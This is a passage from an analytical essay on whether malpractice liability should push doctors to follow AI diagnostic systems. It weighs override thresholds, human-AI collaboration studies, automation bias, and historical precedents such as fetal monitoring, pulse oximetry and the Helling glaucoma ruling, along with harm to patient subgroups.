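A doctor who worries about being sued will presumably give up the overrides she feels least sure of, which helps if she is more often right when she feels sure. She may also give up the overrides that are hardest to explain to a jury, whether or not they are right. A radiologist can point to an old scan that shows the same spot, but she will find it harder to defend a feeling, formed over 20 years, that a shadow looks harmless.

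With these figures, Abbott's standard would lead a doctor who cared only about liability to stop overriding the system. Each of her 50 wrong overrides would expose her to a lawsuit. Her 30 right ones would bring her no legal benefit, and she would not be liable for the 70 errors that she and the system made together. If she stopped overriding, 900 of her patients would get a correct decision, which is 20 more than before but 10 fewer than careful overriding could have achieved.

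### When one mistake is worse than the other

Errors are seldom equally bad. Let *W* be the harm that a wrong override causes and *R* the harm that a right override prevents. If *p* is the probability that the override is right, it does more good than harm when

p × R > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + R)

When *W* and *R* are equal, the threshold is one half, as before. At the prices in the cancer example, a radiologist who dismisses an alarm saves $2,000 if she is right and causes $300,000 of harm if she is wrong, so she should dismiss it only if she is more than 99.3% sure that there is no cancer. The radiologist in the earlier example was right about 98 of the 100 alarms she dismissed, which is below that threshold. On these figures, her two mistakes cost $600,000, and following up the other 98 alarms would have cost $196,000.

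The threshold is much lower for the opposite kind of override, where the system clears a scan but the radiologist is suspicious. Ordering a test costs $2,000 if she is wrong and prevents $300,000 of harm if she is right, so she should order it if she thinks there is even a 0.7% chance of cancer. A legal rule that discouraged all overrides equally would therefore do some good where doctors dismiss alarms but a lot of harm where they question all-clears. Mock jurors in the brain bleed experiment were most forgiving of radiologists who had accepted a mistaken all-clear, even though these figures favor questioning all-clears.

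The thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If acting on a false alarm led to a risky operation and did $100,000 worth of harm, a radiologist who was 80% sure there was no cancer would be right to dismiss the alarm.

Many decisions also have more than two options. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, which leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged. Overrides can therefore help even if fewer than half of them are right, as long as they correct more errors than they introduce.

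### How good the systems are

Some of the best evidence that AI can reduce errors in real patients comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them find cancers.

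Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but these rates make it unlikely that AI found more cancers merely by picking up harmless ones at the expense of dangerous ones.

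The trial is a strong argument for using such a system, but it is not evidence about overrides. Radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, so there was no AI-only group for comparison.

Studies of diagnosis from written cases have tested AI alone. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared five language models' answers on 2,133 cases with 40,762 diagnoses from physicians. Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the models' combined answers beat 85% of the physicians on the cases each physician had diagnosed. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

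There is good evidence that AI makes fewer errors than many doctors on at least some tasks, but the evidence that it makes fewer harmful errors is weaker. A wrong diagnosis may make no difference to treatment or it may kill the patient, and Zöller and colleagues did not examine what treatment would have followed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies up to October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task, not what happened to patients. A hospital or court would need to know how the system's remaining errors compare with doctors' errors in both number and seriousness.

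### When people have the last word

If professionals were good at choosing when to override an AI system, they would do better with the system than it does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered medicine, finance and many other subjects, and the participants included doctors, students and people recruited online. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

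People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or system, working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the system (*g* = 0.46). When the system was better, adding a person made results worse than the system's own (*g* = −0.54).

In one task from the same experimental study, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the system 69%, so wrong overrides outnumbered right ones by four in every 100 reviews. In another task, participants classified pictures of birds. The system alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and people with the system 90%, so right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 17 in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging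 when to trust themselves.

In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations studied, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When such a combination did worse than the AI alone, it was usually because people had replaced good advice with worse answers of their own. This weakens the case for letting professionals override AI freely, since legal pressure to follow a system is likely to arise only where the system is better than the professional.

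The systems in those experiments are also outdated, and most were not generative AI. A successor to that analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), came out in October 2026. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself.

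The newer result bears less directly on overrides. People using a chatbot ask their own questions, and a poor question may get a poor answer. In that case the person never saw the system's best advice, so they cannot have rejected it. This may have happened in a well-known trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The trial gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the physicians used a language model and half did not. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Access to the model hardly helped the physicians, but the threat of liability for overriding it would not have taught them to ask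 better questions.

Doctors may have become better at this since. In a 2026 trial from Stanford and Microsoft, 70 American physicians worked through written cases with an AI system that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. The physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first (Bihorac, 2026, *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*). Both scores are well above those in the 2024 trial, but the cases and the scoring may have differed, so the trials are hard to compare.

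Evidence on clinicians who use language models is still too limited to settle the matter. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten peer-reviewed ones that qualified. Two measured diagnostic accuracy, and their pooled result was compatible with anything from a huge benefit to a huge loss. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it.

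*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real bail decisions by American judges who were given an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made more use of relevant information it lacked and reacted less to striking recent events.

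The algorithm was simple by today's standards, and judges are not sued for negligence over bail. Still, the judges' discretion made decisions less accurate on average, as proponents of liability pressure would expect. But pressure that fell equally on every judge would also have suppressed overrides by the 10% who were improving on the algorithm.

### Using the doctor's opinion without giving her the last word

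Zöller and colleagues were more optimistic about combining people and AI than Vaccaro and colleagues. In their study, groups that mixed physicians and language models diagnosed more accurately than physicians or models alone. Adding even one physician improved every model's accuracy, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

Physicians and models made different mistakes. Each model failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. In about a third of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, often at the top of the list. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, particularly when the models were wrong, so a second model was a less useful check than a physician.

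The physicians in this study, however, diagnosed the cases without seeing the models' answers, so none of them overrode a model. The researchers combined the physicians' and models' ranked lists with a formula. Each diagnosis scored one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for how accurate the list's source had been on other cases. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot, and a model lists a blood clot and then heart failure. With equal weights, pneumonia scores 1, the blood clot 1.5 and heart failure 0.5, so the blood clot comes first even though the physician put it second.

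This result shows that a doctor can know things worth adding to a better system's answer, but not that she can tell when to overrule the system, which is harder. It counts against a liability rule that makes doctors simply follow AI, since their knowledge would go unused, and equally against leaving the final choice to each doctor's judgment. The patient would do best if the doctor formed her own opinion first and the hospital had a tested method for combining it with the system's.

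Legal pressure could easily destroy the independence that this kind of error correction depends on. A doctor who expects to follow the system has little reason to think the case through beforehand. The system's opinion may not be independent either. In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the physician's list, and 3% of the time when it had not. Bihorac warns that such agreement can be reassuring but mean very little.

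### When doctors should have overridden and did not

Proponents of liability pressure assume that professionals reject good advice too often. In several experiments, researchers have looked for the opposite mistake, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The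 planted suggestion was ALS, which is fatal, and it cited a test result that the physicians had never received. Bihorac reports that physicians with accurate advice scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given the planted errors.

Two older experiments found larger effects or more people affected. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on hardly helped. Dratsch and colleagues falsely told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had assessed the mammograms they were reading. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, accuracy on the mammograms with wrong suggestions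 fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

The doctors in these experiments needed to override the AI more often. If fear of lawsuits had made them more reluctant to do so, more of their imaginary patients would have received the wrong diagnosis. But the researchers planted errors far more often than a good system would make them, in half of Qazi's cases and in 12 of Dratsch's last 40. If a system is wrong in one case out of 50, a doctor who accepts all its advice will seldom hurt anyone, and may do less damage than one who has learned to be suspicious and rejects good advice. The experiments are therefore best read as a warning about what happens when a system fails, or when a hospital uses it on patients it was not built for.

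The same doctor can reject good advice from an AI system and follow bad advice, because she cannot tell which is which. Legal pressure does not give her that ability. It only makes her more likely to follow the advice whenever she is in doubt.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared. Most of the 140 studies in the healthcare review reported that people and AI worked well together. This is compatible with what Vaccaro and colleagues found, because a team can easily do better than the doctor alone but worse than the system alone. A patient whose doctor has just started using AI is probably better off than before, even if the system alone would have served her better still.

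How people and systems share the work also matters. Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine independent opinions, whereas most participants in the 2024 meta-analysis saw the AI's answer and then decided for themselves. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In radiology, a system might measure a growth while the radiologist decides whether the patient's history explains it, so neither would need to overrule the other.

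People in experiments also get little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included any such feedback. People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got feedback (*g* = 0.12), and slightly worse when they did not (*g* = −0.17). The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

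Feedback may not be the cause, because these comparisons are between different studies and both overall figures could be due to chance. But people plausibly need to see the results of their overrides to learn which ones are worth making. If so, the experiments underestimate what an experienced radiologist could do with a system she has used for years.

A doctor learns from overriding the AI only if she finds out when she was wrong, and in practice she often doesn't. A patient whose cancer she dismissed may turn up a year later at another hospital. She would find out from a lawsuit, but lawsuits are a poor way to learn because they come years late and concern only the overrides that injured someone badly. She would never hear about the patients she spared a needless biopsy, and would conclude that overriding is dangerous without learning when it is right.

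A hospital can give a doctor better information about her overrides by recording each one and following up the patient. After a few hundred, it would know whether she improves on the AI, and for which kinds of alarm. A few bail judges improved on the algorithm they were given, but many did not. Bihorac suggests that hospitals start before buying an AI, by having it and a physician assess the same case separately and then observing what happens when they disagree. A court that wanted liability to reduce errors could consider whether the hospital had kept such records, as well as whether the doctor had overridden the AI.

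## What earlier liability pressure did for patients

Lawsuits pushed doctors towards new devices long before AI, and researchers have had decades to study the effects on patients. The argument for liability pressure claims that liability changes what professionals do and that the change reduces harm, and this research bears on both claims. Obstetricians and anaesthetists both came to rely on monitors partly because of lawsuits, but the results for patients were very different.

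### The fetal monitor

A baby's heart rate may change if the baby runs short of oxygen during labour. A midwife can check it by listening every 15 minutes or so, and more often near the birth. Since the 1960s, hospitals have also had electronic monitors that continuously record the heartbeat and the mother's contractions. Doctors hoped the monitors would let them deliver babies in trouble before they suffered brain damage, and so prevent cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement. They adopted the monitors before anyone had tested them properly. The first trials comparing them with listening began in 1976, according to *A half century of electronic fetal monitoring and bioethics*.

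*Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) pooled those trials for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The table gives the main results, rounded. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference, and one above 1 means the outcome was more common with the monitor.

| Outcome | Listening, per 1,000 | Monitor, per 1,000 | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
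|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) |
| Birth with forceps or vacuum | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) |
| Seizures in the newborn | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) |
| Cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 | 1.75 (0.84–3.63) |
| Death of the baby | 3 | 3 | 0.86 (0.59–1.23) |

The fetal heart monitor halved the rate of seizures in babies but did not clearly reduce deaths or cerebral palsy, the condition it was meant to prevent. *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports that if 667 women have the monitor instead of a midwife who listens to the baby's heartbeat, one baby avoids a seizure and 15 more women have a caesarean.

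Whether that is a good trade depends on what newborn seizures lead to, which nobody knows. *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor* dismisses the benefit as "ephemeral" because no one has shown that it lasts, and concludes that the monitor has done more harm than good. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the lack of follow-up doesn't show that the seizures were harmless, and the trials were too small to rule out a modest reduction in deaths. Most of the trials also date from before 1994, when caesareans were much rarer. Still, a device that nearly every hospital uses should have better evidence to support it.

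The monitor's weakness is its false alarms. Alfirevic and colleagues cite research in which up to 99.8% of babies with supposedly dangerous heart patterns did not develop cerebral palsy. Staff also disagree about what a recording shows, and the same person may read it differently on another day.

### Why hospitals kept using it

Nearly 90% of American women in labour have electronic fetal monitoring, according to *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), the current guideline from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. The guideline allows staff to listen to the fetal heart at intervals instead if the woman is at low risk and is not receiving oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. The historian Jacqueline Wolf notes that the college has questioned the monitor's value in low-risk pregnancies in bulletins since 1979.

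Lawsuits are part of the reason doctors did not take the college's advice. When a child has cerebral palsy, the family's lawyer can show the jury a worrying stretch of the recording and argue that an earlier caesarean would have prevented it. Without a recording, the lawyer can ask how the doctor knew the baby was well. In Scientific American's *Ob-Gyns Do Too Much Fetal Monitoring*, a doctor describes colleagues who imagine being asked this in court and decide to monitor everyone. Alfirevic and colleagues cite a synthesis of 11 studies in which maternity staff saw the recording as proof that would protect them from criticism and litigation.

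The *Scientific American* writer thinks a fetal monitor recording is as likely to hurt a doctor's defence as to help it. Schifrin (2020), in *Electronic Fetal Monitoring*, responds to two articles that illustrate the problem. One followed a $50 million award over a brain-injured baby. In the other, doctors presented a recording so ambiguous that they could not tell whether to wait or to deliver. An obstetrician in that position knows that a needless caesarean seldom leads to a lawsuit and a delayed one might. Similarly, mock jurors treated missed alarms more harshly than anyone treats false ones.

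Legal pressure is only part of the reason hospitals keep using fetal monitors. The journalist Sarah Kliff, interviewed for WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*, says the monitors are also efficient, because listening to the heartbeat at intervals takes more nurses.

The evidence that lawsuits cause extra caesareans is weaker than critics of fetal monitoring tend to assume. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to study changes in malpractice law. When states capped damages for pain and suffering, which should have made doctors less afraid of being sued, caesareans and complications of labour both became more common. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found something similar in a 2020 study of military hospitals, where doctors seemed to do more caesareans on mothers who could not sue them. A caesarean is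 often convenient for the doctor, but it is surgery, with risks that can also lead to lawsuits. Fear of liability may therefore keep doctors using the monitors while also discouraging some of the caesareans that monitoring prompts.

Monitoring also takes some control away from the mother. A woman attached to a standard monitor cannot move around freely or use a birthing pool. Dakkak and colleagues describe a healthy woman in labour with her third child who asks whether she can take the monitors off to shower. The trial evidence gives her doctor little medical reason to refuse.

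### Safer anaesthesia

Anaesthetists had a better experience. In the early 1980s they were among the most expensive American doctors to insure, and at Harvard's teaching hospitals they accounted for far more than their share of malpractice payments. A committee of Harvard anaesthetists reviewed the claims held by the hospitals' insurer and found that many of the worst injuries began when a patient stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time, for instance because a breathing tube had come loose.

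The committee wrote a short list of minimum precautions, which John Eichhorn, Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues published in 1986 as *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit disconnected. A pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood, was one of several accepted ways to monitor circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards later in 1986 and made the oximeter compulsory from 1990.

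Some insurers helped by giving discounts to anaesthetists who used the new monitors. Several also opened their claim files to researchers, who could then see patterns that no single lawsuit would reveal. In 1989 John Tinker and colleagues reported on 1,097 of these claims. Reviewers thought that better monitoring, mostly with oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors, could have prevented 31.5% of the injuries. That figure is probably too high, because the reviewers knew how each case had ended, but it helped the profession identify monitoring as something to improve.

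Anaesthesia deaths fell, though by how much is disputed. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) reported that they fell from about two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. Robert Lagasse argued in 2002 that the rate was still closer to one in 13,000, and that estimates differed partly because studies had counted different patients and different kinds of death. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that by 2005 anaesthetists were paying less for malpractice insurance, after inflation, than they had 20 years earlier.

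It is harder to show that the monitors were responsible. Eichhorn counted serious accidents caused by anaesthesia among relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. Ten occurred in 757,000 anaesthetics before the standards, five of them fatal. Only one occurred in the 244,000 anaesthetics afterwards, and it was not fatal. At the old rate, the second group would have had about three accidents, so the improvement could be due to chance. Drugs, equipment and training also improved over the same years.

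The largest trial of the oximeter found no benefit to patients. In 1993 Jakob Møller and colleagues reported on 20,802 Danish surgical patients, about half of whom had an oximeter. Staff detected low oxygen in 7.9% of patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without while they were in the operating theatre. But 10% of patients with an oximeter had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of those without, and deaths in hospital were about equal, at 1.1% and 1.0%.

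The oximeter could still be useful, because it is meant to prevent disasters too rare for this trial to measure. At the rate Eichhorn found before the standards, fewer than one accident would be expected across three trials of this size. The case for the oximeter rests on how oxygen loss injures people and how quickly an anaesthetist can reverse it. If the alarm is false, the anaesthetist spends a few seconds checking the tube and the clip, whereas an obstetrician who acts on a false alarm may operate on a healthy woman.

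### The oximeter's blind spot

In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues showed that a device can become standard and still fail some patients more than others. Their paper, *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings of blood oxygen with laboratory tests of arterial blood taken within ten minutes. Among oximeter readings of an apparently acceptable 92–96% at the University of Michigan, the true level was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In a second set of data from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

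Darker skin can interfere with the light an oximeter uses. This has been known since at least 1990, when Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported less accurate readings in Black patients on ventilators. Oximeters became compulsory in American operating theatres the same year.

Lawsuits did little to expose the problem in the intervening 30 years. A patient who goes without oxygen because of a falsely reassuring reading will seldom learn that the reading was wrong, and the doctor can say she relied on a device everyone uses. Black patients were probably still better off with an oximeter than without one. But a rule requiring doctors to accept its readings would have denied oxygen to some patients who needed it, even when they looked ill.

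### A glaucoma test by court order

The Supreme Court of Washington set a standard in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) after hearing about a single patient, whereas the anaesthetists had studied many injuries before writing theirs. Barbara Helling began seeing her ophthalmologists in 1959, and from 1963 she returned several times with symptoms they attributed to her contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32. She had glaucoma, which had already destroyed almost all her peripheral vision. One of the doctors testified that she had probably had it for ten years or longer.

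The profession did not routinely test people under 40 because only about one in 25,000 had the disease, compared with 2–3% of older people. The court still held the doctors negligent, reasoning that the test was harmless and that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as everyone else.

The ruling may have been right, but the judges did not calculate what finding each case would cost. In an invented example, the test costs $10 and wrongly flags 3% of healthy people, who then need $100 of further tests. Testing 25,000 young patients costs $250,000, and following up about 750 false alarms costs another $75,000. Finding the one patient among them with glaucoma therefore costs $325,000, even if the test never misses a case. Saving a 32-year-old's sight could well be worth that, but not if each false alarm led to an operation.

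Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about calling the doctors careless, since they had taken every precaution their profession recommended. He thought the court was really holding them liable because they could have prevented the harm and because Helling should not have to bear the loss.

For *The Impact of Judicial Decisions on Professional Conduct* (1981), law professor Jerry Wiley asked ophthalmologists how they had tested patients before and after the ruling. Many said they had already been testing patients under 40, so the custom that experts described in court may not have been what doctors did. Wiley found little sign that the ruling had changed their practice much. His respondents were recalling what they had done years earlier, and some may have wanted to seem careful. Even so, the survey is a reason not to assume that a famous verdict changes what a profession does,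 or that a court knows what the profession was already doing.

### When liability rises or falls

Individual technologies are a small and unrepresentative sample. Most of the wider research compares states before and after they change their malpractice laws. If fear of lawsuits makes care safer, care should get worse when a state caps damages.

Researchers usually can't detect a benefit to patients from malpractice liability pressure. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies for *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020). Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. In obstetrics, nine of 16 studies found no association with outcomes such as birth injuries. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association. Of 12 studies of other measures, including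 patient safety and whether doctors followed recommended care, five found an association in at least some analyses.

A weakness of this research is that a cap on damages only makes lawsuits less expensive. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied a setting with no lawsuits at all. For many years, American service members could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, although their families could, and so could service members treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber compared these groups and also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved patients to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Where patients could not sue, hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care, with no measurable harm to patients. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive, and service members are younger and fitter than most patients, but the result is consistent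 with doctors giving some care mainly to protect themselves.

Later evidence is mixed. The economist Charles Courtemanche reviewed the research on changes to malpractice law and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce spending without making patients worse off. However, caps did not seem to reduce diagnostic testing or obstetric care. Both are among the areas where people most often complain of defensive practice, so habit or money may explain more of it than fear of being sued does. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that some non-fatal injuries in hospital became more common in states that adopted caps, according to Bates White's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022). Liability might prevent infections or surgical mistakes that rarely kill anyone, and studies that measure only deaths and readmissions could miss this benefit.

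David Hyman and Silver, two law professors, think instead that the results were weak because the malpractice system puts too little financial pressure on hospitals and doctors to overcome their other incentives. That is plausible, since most patients injured by negligence never sue. It is also hard to test, because no state has tried making malpractice liability much heavier.

Outside medicine, the evidence that liability makes drivers more careful is mixed. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, describes studies in which road deaths rose after New Zealand and Quebec replaced lawsuits with no-fault compensation, and others that found no such effect in American states. In *Does Tort Deter?*, van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) call the evidence on whether liability deters harmful behaviour inconclusive.

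Doctors do seem to change how they treat patients when the law changes the standard of care they must meet, as opposed to how much they might have to pay. Some American states used to judge doctors against colleagues in their own area and later switched to a national standard. Frakes reported in 2013 that after the switch, the gap between a state's use of various treatments and tests and the national average shrank by 30–50%. Patients' health did not noticeably change. In 2016, Frakes and Anupam Jena found that quality appeared to improve where the new standard required better care than local doctors had been giving.

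This research is the most relevant to AI because a duty to use or follow an AI system would also change what the law requires. It suggests that doctors would comply with such a duty, but whether patients benefited would depend on whether the duty was a good one.

### Which AI tools resemble the oximeter

Liability pressure helped patients most when doctors had strong reason to think a precaution would work, when false alarms did little harm, and when experts had based the rule on many cases. None of these conditions is enough by itself. The oximeter never had good trial evidence that it saved lives, but its low cost and obvious purpose made up for that. The fetal monitor also had an obvious purpose, but its false alarms could lead to surgery.

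AI-supported breast screening fits the pattern fairly well. In the Swedish trial, it found more cancers without recalling a larger share of healthy women. A false alarm usually means more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, which is unpleasant but much less serious than a caesarean. Screening programmes can also set one rule for everyone, based on thousands of results. Pressure to use such a system would probably help patients.

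A false alarm from a brain bleed detector takes a minute of the radiologist's time if it only prompts a second look at the scan, but it does far more harm if it leads doctors to withhold a drug that a stroke patient needs. A duty to take a second look would therefore resemble the anaesthetists' standards, while a duty to treat every flagged patient as having a bleed would be closer to what happened in obstetrics.

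AI for reading fetal heart recordings is furthest from meeting these conditions. ACOG cites a deep-learning system that detected 79% of babies with dangerously acidic blood, a sign of oxygen shortage, and correctly cleared 78% of the others. If one baby in 100 had the condition, then in 10,000 labours the system would catch 79 of the 100 affected babies and raise 2,178 false alarms, or about 28 for every baby it caught. A lawyer could still truthfully tell a jury that the system detects about four in five of the babies who are in danger. If doctors responded by delivering every flagged baby early, they would repeat what happened with the monitor on a larger scale.

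ACOG recommends against relying primarily on computers to interpret fetal heart recordings. But experts also told obstetricians for decades that they could listen to the heartbeat at intervals in low-risk labours, and most hospitals kept using continuous monitoring. ACOG's guideline also includes a disclaimer that it does not state the standard of care. If a professional body wants doctors to feel free to override an AI system, permitting them to do so is probably not enough. Courts or legislatures would need to treat following the guidance as a defence, and insurers would need to tell doctors so.

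### A reading and a recommendation

Like the radio in the tugboat case, all of these devices supplied information, and a person decided what to do with it. An AI system may also recommend a diagnosis or treatment, so the older examples are an imperfect guide.

A recommendation could be more useful in some ways. Part of the trouble with the fetal monitor was that staff could not agree on how to read it. A British trial called INFANT tested whether software that alerted staff to worrying patterns would help. ACOG reports that among 46,042 women, 0.7% of babies died or suffered serious harm whether or not staff had the software. When experts reviewed the worst outcomes, they found missed opportunities for better care about equally often with the software (40%) and without it (36%). Staff may have needed advice on what to do next as well as a warning, so a system that could reliably tell them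 which babies to deliver might help where the alerts did not.

A recommendation is also legally riskier to ignore than an ambiguous recording. A doctor sued for waiting despite an ambiguous recording can call an expert to testify that it looked acceptable. If a system had told her to deliver the baby immediately, she would have to explain to the jury why she refused. The legal pressure to act would probably be stronger than the pressure from the monitor, even when the recommendation was wrong.

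The duties in these examples also left the doctor's judgment largely intact. An anaesthetist had to use the monitors and watch them, but could still decide that a reading was false. The court in *Helling* justified its ruling partly on the ground that there was "no judgment factor involved" in giving the pressure test. A duty to follow an AI system's recommendation would apply where judgment is involved, and the history of these devices does not show how patients fare under such a duty.

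## Patients for whom the average is a poor guide

An AI system can make fewer errors than doctors overall and still make more in some identifiable group, such as people with a rare disease or people barely represented in its training data. If courts required doctors to follow the system because of its overall record, some patients in that group would be injured even though their own doctors would have decided correctly.

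The objection depends on whether the system does worse than doctors for the group in question. A study that reports only how a system's accuracy varies between groups doesn't show that anyone should ignore the system, because doctors may do even worse with the same patients. Pulse oximeters, for example, were less accurate for Black patients, who were probably still better off with them than without.

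### A hundred patients in a thousand

Suppose an AI system makes the right decision for 920 of 1,000 patients, and doctors do so for 880. For 100 of these patients, however, the doctors are much better than the system. (The figures are invented.)

| | Patients | System right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 860 | 795 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 880 |

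If doctors follow the system for every patient, 40 more patients get the right decision than if doctors rely on their own judgment. If they follow it only for the 900 patients outside the group, 65 more do. Forbidding the system would save 25 correct decisions in the group but lose 65 among the other patients.

A woman who knows she is in the group has no reason to accept a rule that doctors must always follow the system, because the rule lowers her chance of a correct decision from 85% to 60%.

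The doctors' overrides would also be right far more often inside the group than outside it. Suppose each decision has only two options. Inside the group, the system makes 40 errors and the doctors make 15. If they never make the same error, they disagree about 55 patients and the doctors are right about 40 of them, or 73%. If they make some of the same errors, that percentage is higher. Outside the group, the system makes 40 errors and the doctors make 105, so the doctors are right in at most 28% of disagreements. A hospital that pooled all the overrides would find that at most 40% were right, and might tell its doctors to stop overriding the system. It would need to sort the overrides by type of patient to see that doctors should continue overriding it in one group.

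The gain of 65 depends on doctors being able to tell who belongs to the group. Suppose a doctor recognises only half of its members and mistakes 90 other patients for members. She uses her own judgment for everyone she believes is a member and follows the system for the rest. On average she makes 926 correct decisions, compared with 920 if she always followed the system. If she mistakes 270 other patients for members, the total falls to 913.

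She doesn't need to be certain about any one patient. Relying on her own judgment raises the chance of a correct decision by 25 percentage points if the patient belongs to the group, and lowers it by about 7 points if not. If *q* is the probability that the patient belongs, she should set the system aside when

q × 25 > (1 − q) × 7.2, or q > 22%

With no information about the patient, *q* is 10% and she should follow the system. A fairly modest clue could change that.

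### What Berz wants before there is a duty

In a short post on English law, Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024), Berz first argued that a better average cannot by itself create a duty. She said that a claimant may be unable to show that the doctor acted unreasonably, because the doctor knew too little about the system. In her 2026 article, she also argues that if courts looked only at overall accuracy, they could approve a practice that helps most patients while racial minorities and people with rare conditions bear more of the misdiagnoses.

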